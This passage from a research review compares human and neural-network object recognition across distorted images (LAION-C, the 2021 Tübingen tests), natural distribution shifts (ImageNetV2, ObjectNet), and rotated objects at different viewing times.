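| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it lost no accuracy on natural images, but on most rendition tests it was only about 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample of the same size. This ratio hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images, so more photographs would probably not have closed the gap.

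The missing renditions explain the drop, because replacing 13 million photographs with renditions was enough to restore the accuracy, even without the many collages, images with text and other unclear cases that the strict classifier had also thrown out.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that this directly challenges the 2023 conclusion, but the two sets of measurements are compatible. CLIP needs to have trained on sketches, though not on images that closely resemble a particular test sketch. Photographs helped a little, since models that had trained on more of them needed fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy.

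Neither experiment included people or tested the distortions on which models had beaten people, such as noise, low contrast and rotation. In 2021 people still did better than models on sketches and silhouettes, so sketches in the training data had not given models the lead on those images. The 2024 team expected their finding to hold for other kinds of image but left those tests to later work. Removing every noisy photograph from a web collection would be harder than removing drawings, because noise comes in all degrees.

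### What nobody outside Google can check about Noisy Student

Outside researchers can't run the same experiment on Noisy Student, because its unlabelled images came from JFT, a private dataset. They can't search it for blurred or noisy photographs, count them, or remove them and retrain the network.

The published procedure gives only indirect evidence of whether the training images included distortions. Xie and colleagues removed ImageNet's validation images from JFT, which guards against duplicates but would leave other distorted images in place. Their filter for low-confidence images probably removed many heavily distorted ones, because low confidence usually indicates an image unlike those in ImageNet. Slightly blurred or grainy photographs could easily have passed the filter.

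Some of the exposure was deliberate. Noisy Student's training used a tool called RandAugment to make random edits to images, including rotating them and changing their contrast and colour. These edits resemble three of the 2021 manipulations (rotation, low contrast and altered colour) but not eidolons or phase noise.

Xie and colleagues also tried their method on YFCC100M, a public collection, so others could study a version of it trained on images they can inspect. But the network that beat people was trained on JFT, and it is still unknown how much of its lead came from distortions it had already seen.

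### What have people been exposed to?

People have also had years of visual experience, including of rain, dusk, dirty windows and objects out of focus. If human robustness comes from that experience, then comparing people with models means comparing two kinds of practice, and young children should be much less robust than adults.

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested how well 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15 and nine adults recognize objects in distorted images, over 23,474 trials. One group saw photographs with salt-and-pepper noise on up to 35% of the pixels, another saw eidolons, and a third saw cue-conflict images. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants then answered by pointing to one of 16 pictures.

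Children aged four to six made more errors than adults even on undistorted images. Much of the difference came from particular categories. The children recognised 36% of the clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did almost as well as adults on cars and airplanes. As noise or eidolon distortion increased, their accuracy fell by about the same proportion as that of adults. The children did better on distorted images than networks trained only on ImageNet.

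Huber and colleagues then estimated how many images a person has seen by a given age. They multiplied the time spent awake by the number of fixations per second, which ranged from 2.56 in the youngest group to 3.42 in adults. Because the view often barely changes between fixations, they also made lower estimates by counting one new image every second, every eight seconds or every minute.

Adolescents aged 13 to 15 have seen about 779 million images, even if every fixation counts as a new one. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images, went through them twice, for a total of 7.2 billion. Both recognised about 65% of the moderately and heavily distorted images, so the network needed roughly ten times as many images to do as well. The comparison depends partly on how images are counted. BiT-M trained on only 14 million different photographs, and on one count of distinct images it was about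 level with six- and seven-year-olds. But it saw each photograph many times, and counting every presentation puts it well above the children's total.

The comparison with networks favours people in one respect. Huber and colleagues used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, because they did not want to frustrate the children. They did not similarly select images that networks found easy. The comparison between children and adults is more reliable, although each experiment included only three adults.

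The number of images is also a crude measure of experience. Children move through continuous scenes and can touch the objects in them. They may have inherited useful assumptions from evolution, and Huber and colleagues suggest that dreaming could provide extra training images. The method was unsuitable for children under four, so the study can't separate what is inborn from what is learned early. But few five-year-olds have had much practice with salt-and-pepper noise, so people's ability to recognise noisy pictures is unlikely to come from having seen many of them.

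A fair test would use distortions that are new to people and models alike.

### LAION-C and its six invented distortions

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to use distortions so artificial that they would rarely occur even in a web-scale collection, but which still tested abilities relevant to recognising objects. Covering an object with shapes, for example, tests whether an observer can complete it from the visible parts, which even infants can do to some extent.

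| Distortion | What happens to the photograph | Weakest to strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Small photographs of matching average colour replace square tiles | Tiles 4 to 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour channels separate | 4 to 20 regions |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent line segments replace the image, each in the average colour of its area | 224 to 60 vertical sections |
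| Geometric Shapes | Circles, squares, stars and other shapes cover the image | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Small patches from other photographs cover the image | 100 to 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Neighbouring squares become much lighter or darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |

The shapes cover 62% of the object at the weakest setting and 93% at the strongest, while the stickers cover 66% and 92%.

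The photographs come from ImageNet's validation set. Li and colleagues chose 273 for each of 16 categories, excluding any that showed objects from two categories. Applying six distortions at five strengths produced 131,040 images. Using validation photographs improves on the 2021 benchmark, whose originals came from ImageNet's training set. Very few of the photographs are likely to be in LAION either, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates there for only 0.14% of ImageNet's validation images.

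Nineteen students took part in the laboratory experiment. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, long enough for several eye movements, and then had two seconds to click on a category. They practised on clean images and on distortions not used in the main experiment. Each student then judged 600 images, 300 with each of two distortions, and the experiment had 11,400 trials in total. Only about six students saw each distortion.

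### How new are the distortions?

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web images than ImageNet-C is. One is the search of LAION-400M, which easily found ImageNet-C's distortions. This shows that the older distortions appear on the web, but it doesn't prove that the new ones are absent. Pictures made of many small photographs are popular, and the code for Glitched was inspired by a public program for producing glitch effects, though Li and colleagues say their version is more intense than earlier ones.

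They also compared how difficult the tests are. Modern models' scores level off near the top on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories, but are lower and much more spread out on LAION-C. Difficulty is only indirect evidence of novelty, because an image that is 90% covered would be hard to recognise even for a model that had trained on many similar images.

The remaining evidence is a statistical measure, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). To calculate it, a network converts every image in two collections into a vector of features. Each collection then has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together. The distance is

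FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The first term measures how far apart the means are. The second measures how differently the features are spread, where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both collections have the same mean and covariance, the FID is zero. Li and colleagues used features from a CLIP-trained vision transformer and found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

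This is good evidence that LAION-C differs more from typical web images. But FID compares whole collections, so a rare type of image would barely affect it. If one LAION image in a thousand looked like a LAION-C image, that would still be 400,000 training examples. It is therefore safer to call the distortions rare than unseen, and for models with private training data, such as GPT-4o, even their rarity is an assumption.

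The distortions are not all completely new to people either. People often see objects through leaves or fences, which resembles the covering distortions more closely than anything they see resembles Vertical Lines.

### Who did better on LAION-C?

Li and colleagues evaluated 58 models and reported scores for each distortion for 18 of them. The best overall was EVA-G, a very large vision transformer trained first to fill in hidden parts of images and then on ImageNet's labels. The table averages accuracy over the five distortion strengths. The best model and the best person may differ from row to row.

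| Distortion | Best model | EVA-G | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance Checkerboard | 98.6% | 97.2% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric Shapes | 81.0% | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |
| Vertical Lines | 58.2% | 53.6% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 70.8% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 48.8% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Average of the six | 70.5% | 67.5% | 55.2% | 47.0% |

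Models were far ahead of people on Luminance Checkerboard, Geometric Shapes and Stickers. On the other three distortions, the best models and the best people were within five points of each other. At the strongest setting of Vertical Lines, people did better than every model.

EVA-G beat the average person by 20.5 points overall, about twice Noisy Student's lead in 2021. More than nine-tenths of EVA-G's lead came from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On Mosaic and Glitched, it was no better than the average person, so a benchmark made only of distortions like these would have shown no lead.

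Only nine of the 18 listed models scored above the average person. The six older convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 19% and 33%. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. People are still more robust than networks of this kind, as they were in 2018.

GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% on a sample of 48,000 images. Both did better than the average person overall but worse on Mosaic and Glitched. On Mosaic, GPT-4o trailed by 8 points and Gemini by 16. Their explanations suggest one reason is that they sometimes named smaller pictures within the image instead of its main subject. When GPT-4o misclassified an image covered with stickers, it had typically named something shown on the stickers. It also labelled a mosaic of a fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles showed butterflies.

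These 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini are the newest systems in the study. No later model appears to have a published LAION-C score, so the results probably understate what the best systems of late 2026 can do. The results also can't show whether newer models have overtaken people on Mosaic or on the strongest Vertical Lines distortions.

### How much information is left in the images?

At the strongest settings, some LAION-C images look like meaningless patterns. If a distortion had destroyed all trace of the object, people and models could only guess, and a tie between them would be little evidence that they are equally robust.

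To find out how much remained, Li and colleagues further trained ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on the distortions. They used more than 336,000 distorted images made from ImageNet's training photographs, then tested the model on LAION-C.

| Distortion | ViT-H before | ViT-H after | Best person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 55.3% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 78.7% |
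| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 63.4% |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 40.4% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 35.7% |

Most of the images, including many that people got wrong, therefore still contain enough information to identify the object. On the strongest Vertical Lines distortion, where people had beaten every model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Accuracy on undistorted images fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%.

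The model's scores after training can't be compared fairly with people's, because people had no such practice. Li and colleagues suspect that the model learned to use features people would not use, and they advise against training on LAION-C except for analysis.

The large gains also support the claim that the distortions were new. Vertical Lines had been difficult for ViT-H mainly because the distortion was unfamiliar. The argument is weaker for Luminance Checkerboard, where the score was already 88.2% and had little room to rise. This distortion may be easy for modern models whether or not they have seen it before.

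### Could the design explain the models' lead?

Li and colleagues plotted the best model against the best person for each distortion and strength. This favors the models, because there were far more of them than people, and a larger group is more likely to include a high score. But the models' lead doesn't depend on this choice. EVA-G alone was well ahead of the average person and 12 points ahead of the best-person score of 55.2%, which no individual achieved because it combines the highest scores from different people on different distortions.

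The best human scores are likely to be partly luck. Each participant saw about 60 images at each strength of a distortion, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about six points, and the best human score is the highest of six. Each model classified thousands of images per condition, except for GPT-4o and Gemini, which classified 1,600. Small differences between the best person and the best model, such as the four-point human lead on Mosaic, therefore mean little.

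The choice of distortion strengths affects the size of the gap more. Li and colleagues adjusted each distortion until either people or one model, a ViT-B, could only guess at the strongest setting. Milder settings would have brought both sides closer to perfect scores and narrowed the gap. The listed ViT-B models are also much weaker than EVA-G, so a stronger model can still do well at a setting where a ViT-B can only guess. The 20-point lead therefore applies only to these settings. However, EVA-G was more than 40 points ahead of the average person on Geometric Shapes and the checkerboard, and modest changes in strength would be very unlikely to reverse that.

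Li and colleagues chose distortions in a way that put the models at a disadvantage. They started with a larger set, found that current models handled the simpler distortions well, and looked for ones that would be harder for them.

Stickers and Geometric Shapes cover parts of an object, so they could have been less unfamiliar to models trained to fill in hidden patches of images. EVA-G was trained this way, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain some of the models' success. Such training can't be sufficient by itself. The larger of two BEiT-v2 models also had it but averaged only 28% over the two distortions, while a large CLIP-trained transformer without it averaged 39%.

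Backgrounds are a more serious concern, because the distortions are new but the scenes behind the objects are typical ImageNet scenes. If stickers hide a fish completely, a few visible patches of water may be enough to make "fish" a good guess. Li and colleagues think that the models very probably use such clues, since some models classify images correctly when almost nothing of the object is visible. A model that relies on the water gets the answer right without recognising the fish, and could fail when the same fish lies on a kitchen table. People could have used the background too, but their lower scores suggest that they used it less. Blanking out the backgrounds before adding the stickers would show directly how much of the models' lead remains without them.

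## Who does better on ordinary photographs from a new source?

Ordinary photographs from a new source are also out-of-distribution, and this case is called a natural distribution shift. In 2020, five trained people recognised such photographs with almost the same accuracy as photographs from the original source, while every network in the same test lost accuracy. Networks have since overtaken the best of those people on photographs from the original source. People probably still do better on household objects in odd places and positions.

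### Five people label ImageNet and its replica

Even the best networks scored about 11 points lower on ImageNetV2, the 2019 repeat of ImageNet's test set, than on the original. Either the networks had adapted too closely to the original collection, or the new photographs were harder. If they were harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*.

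The usual measure, top-1 accuracy, accepts only one label per image, which is often unfair. A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, all of them ImageNet classes. One picture of a groom and a woman in a gown has the official label "picket fence". Shankar and colleagues therefore used multi-label accuracy. If L(x) is the set of all correct labels for image x, and f(x) is the answer of a person or network, then

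multi-label accuracy = the share of images for which f(x) is in L(x)

To build these sets, three members of the team spent three months judging 182,597 answers that 72 networks had given to 40,683 images. About 18% of the ImageNet images had more than one correct label. The typical network scored 8.9 points higher by this measure than by top-1 accuracy, but the ranking of networks hardly changed.

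Five members of the team then labelled 1,000 images from each collection, shuffled together. They chose among all 1,000 classes with no time limit and spent a median of 26 seconds per image. FixRes had been trained on a billion Instagram images, and AdvProp partly on adversarial examples.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | −0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | −0.8 |
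| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | +0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | −0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | −0.7 |
| FixRes | 95.5% | 89.6% | −5.9 |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% | −5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | −8.4 |

(Some changes differ by 0.1 from the subtraction because of rounding.)

With 1,000 images per collection, each person's change has a margin of error of about two points. The human changes are therefore indistinguishable from zero, although a real loss of about a point is possible. The networks' losses are well outside their margins of error. The new photographs were evidently not much harder for people, so general difficulty does not explain the networks' losses well.

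### Why the labellers' training matters

People who label ImageNet images without training make two kinds of error that have little to do with eyesight. They may not know that a suitable class exists, or how to tell two similar animals apart. If the participants had not been trained, the test would have measured their knowledge of the classes and of animals as much as their vision.

The five labellers practised on 3,000 ImageNet images. They drilled difficult groups such as terriers, monkeys and stingrays with immediate feedback, and wrote a guide to 431 classes. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs of each class.

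The human labellers practised only on photographs from the original ImageNet, so they too could have adapted to its peculiarities, but their scores barely dropped on ImageNetV2. A more serious worry is that A, B and C might have remembered the test images, which they had already seen while building the label sets. They took a six-month break to reduce this risk. D and E, who had never seen the images, also lost less than a point and beat every network on both collections.

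Five researchers who spent months on ImageNet are hardly typical of most people, and Shankar and colleagues left open whether less experienced labellers would lose as little accuracy. The labellers also had far more time than the 200 milliseconds allowed in the Tübingen experiments, so their scores reflect careful inspection rather than rapid recognition.

### Models pass the best person, except on objects

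The networks of 2020 and the labellers made mistakes on different kinds of images. All five labellers misclassified the same ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks misclassified the same 27 images, 19 of which showed objects, including a cup and a nail. On the 590 object classes, the labellers scored between 96.7% and 99.8% across ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while FixRes scored 95.0% on ImageNet and 89.1% on ImageNetV2.

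Two years later, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, compared two newer models with person E, the best of the five labellers. ViT-3B is a vision transformer with three billion parameters, and Greedy Soups combines the weights of several trained networks. A panel of five experts reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by ViT-3B and found that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label. The team then updated the label sets and rescored the models and people on the 1,000 original ImageNet images that the labellers had seen.

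| | All classes | Animals and other organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Best person | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both models beat the best person overall, but neither did on objects. The human lead over Greedy Soups on objects was about one image, which is effectively a tie. The models' overall lead comes from the organisms, where Greedy Soups was three points ahead.

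ImageNet has 410 classes of organisms, 118 of them dog breeds. The kuvasz and the Great Pyrenees are both large white dogs, and telling them apart depends on small differences that most people never need to learn. A network trains many times over on roughly a thousand labelled photographs of each breed, while the labellers had a guide and 100 examples.

Some photographs may not contain enough information to identify a dog's breed, particularly if the dog is a mix, and the official label often comes from the owner's caption. Many of the finer animal classes also have inconsistent boundaries, and a network trained on ImageNet can learn ImageNet's version of them. Part of the machines' lead on animals therefore probably comes from knowing how ImageNet assigns labels, not from better vision. The 2021 comparison used 16 everyday categories, none of them breeds, so Noisy Student's lead there needs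 a different explanation.

The review may also have favoured the models slightly, because the panel re-examined images that a model had got wrong but not images that only the person had got wrong. The effect is probably small, since Shankar and colleagues had already checked the human answers once, but it could still matter because ViT-3B's overall lead is only about four images.

Highly accurate models still made strange mistakes. The panel classed about 36% of Greedy Soups' remaining errors, or about 90 images in 20,000, as "major", meaning obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes. In one major error, ViT-3B labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

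These human and model scores cover only the original ImageNet images, so they don't show whether people or models did better on ImageNetV2. If Greedy Soups' accuracy fell as much there as AdvProp's did, it would score about 93%, behind four of the five people. Its accuracy may well have fallen less. When Vasudevan and colleagues checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent errors on ImageNetV2, 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels.

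### Household objects in odd places

ImageNetV2 closely imitates ImageNet, so the shift is mild. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) created a larger shift with *ObjectNet*, for which they paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app assigned the room, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, so a plate might stand on its edge in a bedroom. An animated box on the phone's screen showed workers how to position the object.

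ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It has no training set, and its licence forbids training on the images.

Networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, counting only the classes the two datasets share. ResNet-152 recognised only 29% of the ObjectNet images, and its accuracy varied by 15 to 20 points between the best and worst rooms, rotations and viewpoints. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable conditions, most of the loss disappeared.

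People scored about 95%, but Barbu and colleagues called this result preliminary. It came from seven annotators who said which objects were present in a scene. A network instead had to give the one label the photographer intended, even if the photograph also showed other objects.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, Borji (2021) objected that testing networks on whole photographs mixes recognising an object with finding it. He drew a box around the intended object in 18,574 photographs and gave networks only the contents of the box. Their accuracy rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Clutter thus accounted for much of the drop in accuracy, but the networks still did far worse than on ImageNet.

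Borji also judged that many ObjectNet images are hard even for people. Later measurements suggest that people get few of them wrong when they can take their time. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, showed people cropped photographs from ImageNet and ObjectNet and asked them to pick the object's name from 50 options. In the laboratory, 12 participants were nearly 100% correct when they had ten seconds to look. In the much larger online experiment, people did equally well on both collections. Cropping removed the clutter, so these scores measure how well people recognise an object, not how well they find it.

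*The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) asked people to type an object's name instead of choosing one. With unlimited viewing time, people named 94% of objects in whole photographs and 96% in cropped ones. CoCa, a vision-language model from 2022 and the best model in the study, scored 70% and 75% when choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

Those gaps of more than 20 points probably exaggerate the human advantage. The researchers used only images that eight volunteers had all named correctly, and older networks did especially badly on three of the nine categories. In another experiment, people saw each image for only 200 milliseconds and chose from ten categories. They scored 92%, and CoCa did about as well.

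### A high score or a small drop?

A model can do well on new photographs simply because it does well on all photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore separated accuracy on the new images from what they call effective robustness. They took 78 standard networks trained on ImageNet and plotted each network's accuracy on the old test images against its accuracy on the new ones. After a logit transformation, the points lay close to a straight line:

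logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b

Here β(x) is the accuracy on new images that one would expect from a standard network with accuracy x on the old ones, and a and b come from the fit. The effective robustness of a model f is how far it exceeds this expectation:

ρ(f) = accuracy on new images − β(accuracy on old images)

Two invented models show how the measures can give conflicting results. Suppose that standard networks that score 80% on the old images usually score 70% on the new ones, and those that score 92% usually score 84%.

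| | Old images | New images | Drop | Expected on new images | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 70% | +4 points |
| Model B | 92% | 82% | 10 points | 84% | −2 points |

Model B recognises more of the new photographs, so it is the better choice for someone who only needs correct answers. Model A's accuracy drops less and is higher than its accuracy on the original images would predict, so its training method is more interesting to someone trying to make accuracy carry over to new sources. A small drop is not enough by itself, since a model that guesses at random has no drop. For Taori and colleagues, a useful training method should improve both effective robustness and accuracy on the new images.

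In the 2020 experiment, people did well by both measures. Person D and FixRes scored almost the same on ImageNet (95.7% and 95.5%), but Person D scored five points higher on ImageNetV2.

A lead on noise and blur is a poor guide to who will do better on ordinary photographs from a new source. Noisy Student beat people by about ten points on laboratory distortions, but on ImageNetV2 its top-1 accuracy fell by 7.5 points, where a standard network of the same accuracy would have lost 8.6, so its effective robustness was only 1.1 points. Its 83.7% on ImageNet-A is weaker evidence, because that test's photographs were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. Across the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between effective robustness on artificial corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was just 0.24.

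*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that the accuracy gap between ImageNet and seven natural shifts was up to 75% smaller for CLIP models, which were not trained on ImageNet's labels, than for models that were. People perform equally well on ImageNet and ObjectNet, and Mayo and colleagues later found that CLIP came closer to this than other model families.

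### Where the tests stand in 2025 and 2026

Models now score much higher on ObjectNet than they did in 2019. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from Meta that learn from captioned images, as CLIP does, and then from captioned video. An intermediate version scored 87.1% on the ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, about three times ResNet-152's score. The final model averaged 86.6% over six test sets, including ObjectNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet.

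The progress came from changes to the training procedure as well as from more data. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that training on larger and more varied collections was the only method that helped across several natural shifts. Bolya and colleagues later kept the training set fixed at 2.3 billion captioned images and changed the training procedure. Several changes, such as larger batches and a higher final resolution, raised average accuracy on the six sets more than accuracy on ImageNet. Heavier cropping, brightness changes and mirroring added 2.4 points on ObjectNet.

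On ObjectNet, the model accuracy of 87.1% is about eight points below the preliminary human figure of 95%. The human task was different and more lenient. But people also reached 94% when they had to type a single name for the object, and nearly 100% on cropped photographs, so they probably still do better than models when they have time to look.

The comparison on ImageNetV2 is less clear. The same intermediate version of Perception Encoder scored 83.2% on ImageNet and 78.2% on ImageNetV2, a loss of five points, while the labellers lost less than one. However, the model's scores are top-1 accuracies, a measure that tends to exaggerate the loss. Earlier networks lost about 11 points in top-1 accuracy but five to eight under multi-label scoring. The labellers' results date from the winter of 2019–20, and no one appears to have published a multi-label comparison between people and the models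 of 2025 or 2026 on these photographs.

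## Do people win when they have more time to look?

With unlimited viewing time, people recognise objects in unusual poses almost perfectly. In a 2024 comparison, they did far better than networks built only to classify images, though Google's Gemini 1.5 models did nearly as well as people. In a November 2026 experiment in which people and models answered questions about pictures, extra time let people outperform several models, but not the best ones.

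### What a 200-millisecond look measures

The human scores that Noisy Student beat in 2021 came from masked, 200-millisecond exposures, and Geirhos and colleagues called the result "human feedforward performance". This time limit makes sense for testing whether a network is a good model of fast human vision. With unlimited time, people can inspect an object part by part or reason about what it might be. An ordinary classifier can do neither, so a human lead might come from reasoning rather than better vision.

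The limit of a fifth of a second also restricts how well people can do. Someone sorting photographs or reading an X-ray has much longer to look, and an employer choosing between that person and a program would want to know how well each does under working conditions.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, offers a way to keep these two purposes apart. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves in a particular test. For example, English speakers know English grammar but still lose track of a long sentence with several nested clauses, because working memory is limited. Similarly, a person who can't name an upside-down chair after a glimpse may still be able to recognise upside-down chairs.

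Firestone recommends "species-fair" comparisons, which allow for the different constraints on humans and machines. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as a blurry retina, or give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of answers or a brief exposure. If a difference in behaviour then disappears, it probably came from the constraint. Brief exposures are therefore good for looking for similarities between human and machine processing, but they can't show how well people can see.

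No machine limit corresponds exactly to 200 milliseconds, because presentation time has no direct equivalent for an algorithm that keeps no internal state (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020, *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*). An ordinary classifier gives the same answer however long the picture stays on the screen. Funke and colleagues conclude that human and machine accuracies have to be interpreted together with the timing of the experiment.

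Every condition in the 2021 experiment had a time limit, so we can't tell from its data whether people would have caught up with Noisy Student if they'd had longer to look. Extra time can't restore detail that noise or blur has removed, and on LAION-C people had 2.5 seconds per image and still scored well below the best model. An object in an odd position is different because all its detail is still in the image.

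### Objects in unusual poses

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people at several viewing times. They made 147 images without backgrounds from 3D computer models of 51 kinds of object, including a canoe, a corkscrew and a crib. The object was upright in 51 images and rotated in three dimensions in the other 96.

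Half of the 24 participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and half for 150 milliseconds, followed by a flickering checkerboard mask for half a second. They then chose between two names, one of them correct, with no time limit. Afterwards they judged the same images again with no mask and unlimited viewing time, and took two seconds on average.

The models had to make the same choice between two names. For the five pure vision networks, the researchers took the name with the higher output as the answer. They gave the VLMs the image and both names and asked for an answer of one or two words.

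| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP, a successor to CLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

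Guessing gives 50% in this test, so the scores look closer together than they are. If an observer knows the answer for a share k of the images and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is

p = k + (1 − k)/2, which gives k = 2p − 1

By this formula, people recognized about 40% of the rotated objects after 40 milliseconds, 77% after 150 milliseconds and 98% with no time limit. The five vision networks recognized about 34% on average.

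People fell to the networks' level only at 40 milliseconds. At 150 milliseconds, less time than participants had in 2021, people were already 21 points ahead of the average vision network and 18 ahead of SWAG. The short exposure in 2021 therefore can't fully explain why the two studies reached opposite results. The images matter too, because most of the 2021 distortions change texture or colour but not the object's layout, while turning an object in depth changes its outline and hides some of its parts.

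Whether people beat the VLMs did depend on viewing time. GPT-4o was 15 points ahead of people at 40 milliseconds, about four behind at 150 milliseconds and 14 behind with no time limit. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat people at both short exposures but trailed them by 1.2 points, or about one of the 96 images, when there was no limit.

Gemini's score may be due to training on pictures of these same objects. Ollikka and colleagues could not rule this out, because the 3D models were available online. They were confident that the computer-generated look of the images had not confused the vision networks, because all five scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10 degrees.

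### Images chosen because Noisy Student failed

Ollikka and colleagues used a network, Noisy Student, to choose the images. They rendered 180 random rotations of each object and ran the network on all of them. For each object, they kept one unusual pose that the network recognised and, where possible, one that it did not. The network had no failures on six objects, so they kept 51 poses that it recognised and 45 that it did not.

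They chose Noisy Student because it had done best of the 38 networks tested in Abbas and Deny's *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022). That test used 27,540 computer-generated images of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a shopping cart, turned around one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points from nearly upright poses to unusual ones, but Noisy Student's fell by only 14.5.

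Ollikka and colleagues cite this figure as the share of random poses on which Noisy Student fails. It is the drop from the upright score, so the network must fail on at least that share, about one pose in seven. The failure rate also depends on the test. All the networks did worst when an object was turned 90 degrees in depth. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around three axes at once and also changed their size, Noisy Student's accuracy was 75%.

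Models had beaten people on rotated images in 2021, but those images were flat photographs rotated as a whole, and Noisy Student's training had included such rotations. Abbas and Deny found that Noisy Student was very robust to these rotations but less robust to objects rotated in depth, which changes the view in ways that rotating a photograph can't.

Abbas and Deny judged which of Noisy Student's errors a person would avoid, but they didn't test any people. The network confused a tank with a shield and a cannon with a harp, which seem unlikely human mistakes. It also failed to identify a hammerhead shark whose head was out of sight, but a person would probably have failed too. On frames from videos filmed by people walking around real objects, the 38 networks scored on average only 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2. Everyday changes of viewpoint are evidently milder than random rotations.

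Picking images that one network gets wrong could easily make all networks look bad, since they tend to fail on the same images. Funke and colleagues had already found a case where the choice of images created a difference between people and machines. Ullman and colleagues had reported that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but that their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks below a critical size, while a network's accuracy declines gradually. But they had chosen the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches using a network's own responses, the network's accuracy collapsed in the same way.

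To check for this kind of bias, Ollikka and colleagues separately analysed the 51 rotated images that Noisy Student had classified correctly. The five vision networks averaged 80.0% on these, compared with 54.2% on the images Noisy Student had misclassified, so the selection did lower their scores. But people with unlimited time were nearly 100% correct on the easier set, while the best network scored 82%. If anything, that subset favours the networks, because it leaves out every pose that one of them had misclassified.

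A rough correction is possible. If Noisy Student fails on 14.5% of random poses, a representative sample would contain 14.5% of the difficult kind instead of 47%:

0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2% ≈ 76%

The average vision network would then be about six points ahead of people when they have 40 milliseconds to look, but still 12 points behind when they have 150 milliseconds and 23 points behind when they have no time limit. The true failure rate for these rotations may be higher, which would make the networks' scores slightly lower.

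Another source of bias remains after the check, because Noisy Student also supplied the wrong answers. The wrong answer was the network's mistaken label where it had failed, and usually its second guess where it had succeeded. Other networks are probably more likely than people to choose those labels. For the canoe, the wrong options in the two rotated poses were "hair slide" and "toaster". A person can rule out "toaster" without being sure that the shape is a canoe, so people might score well below 98.9% if they had to name the objects themselves.

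### What people may do with the extra time

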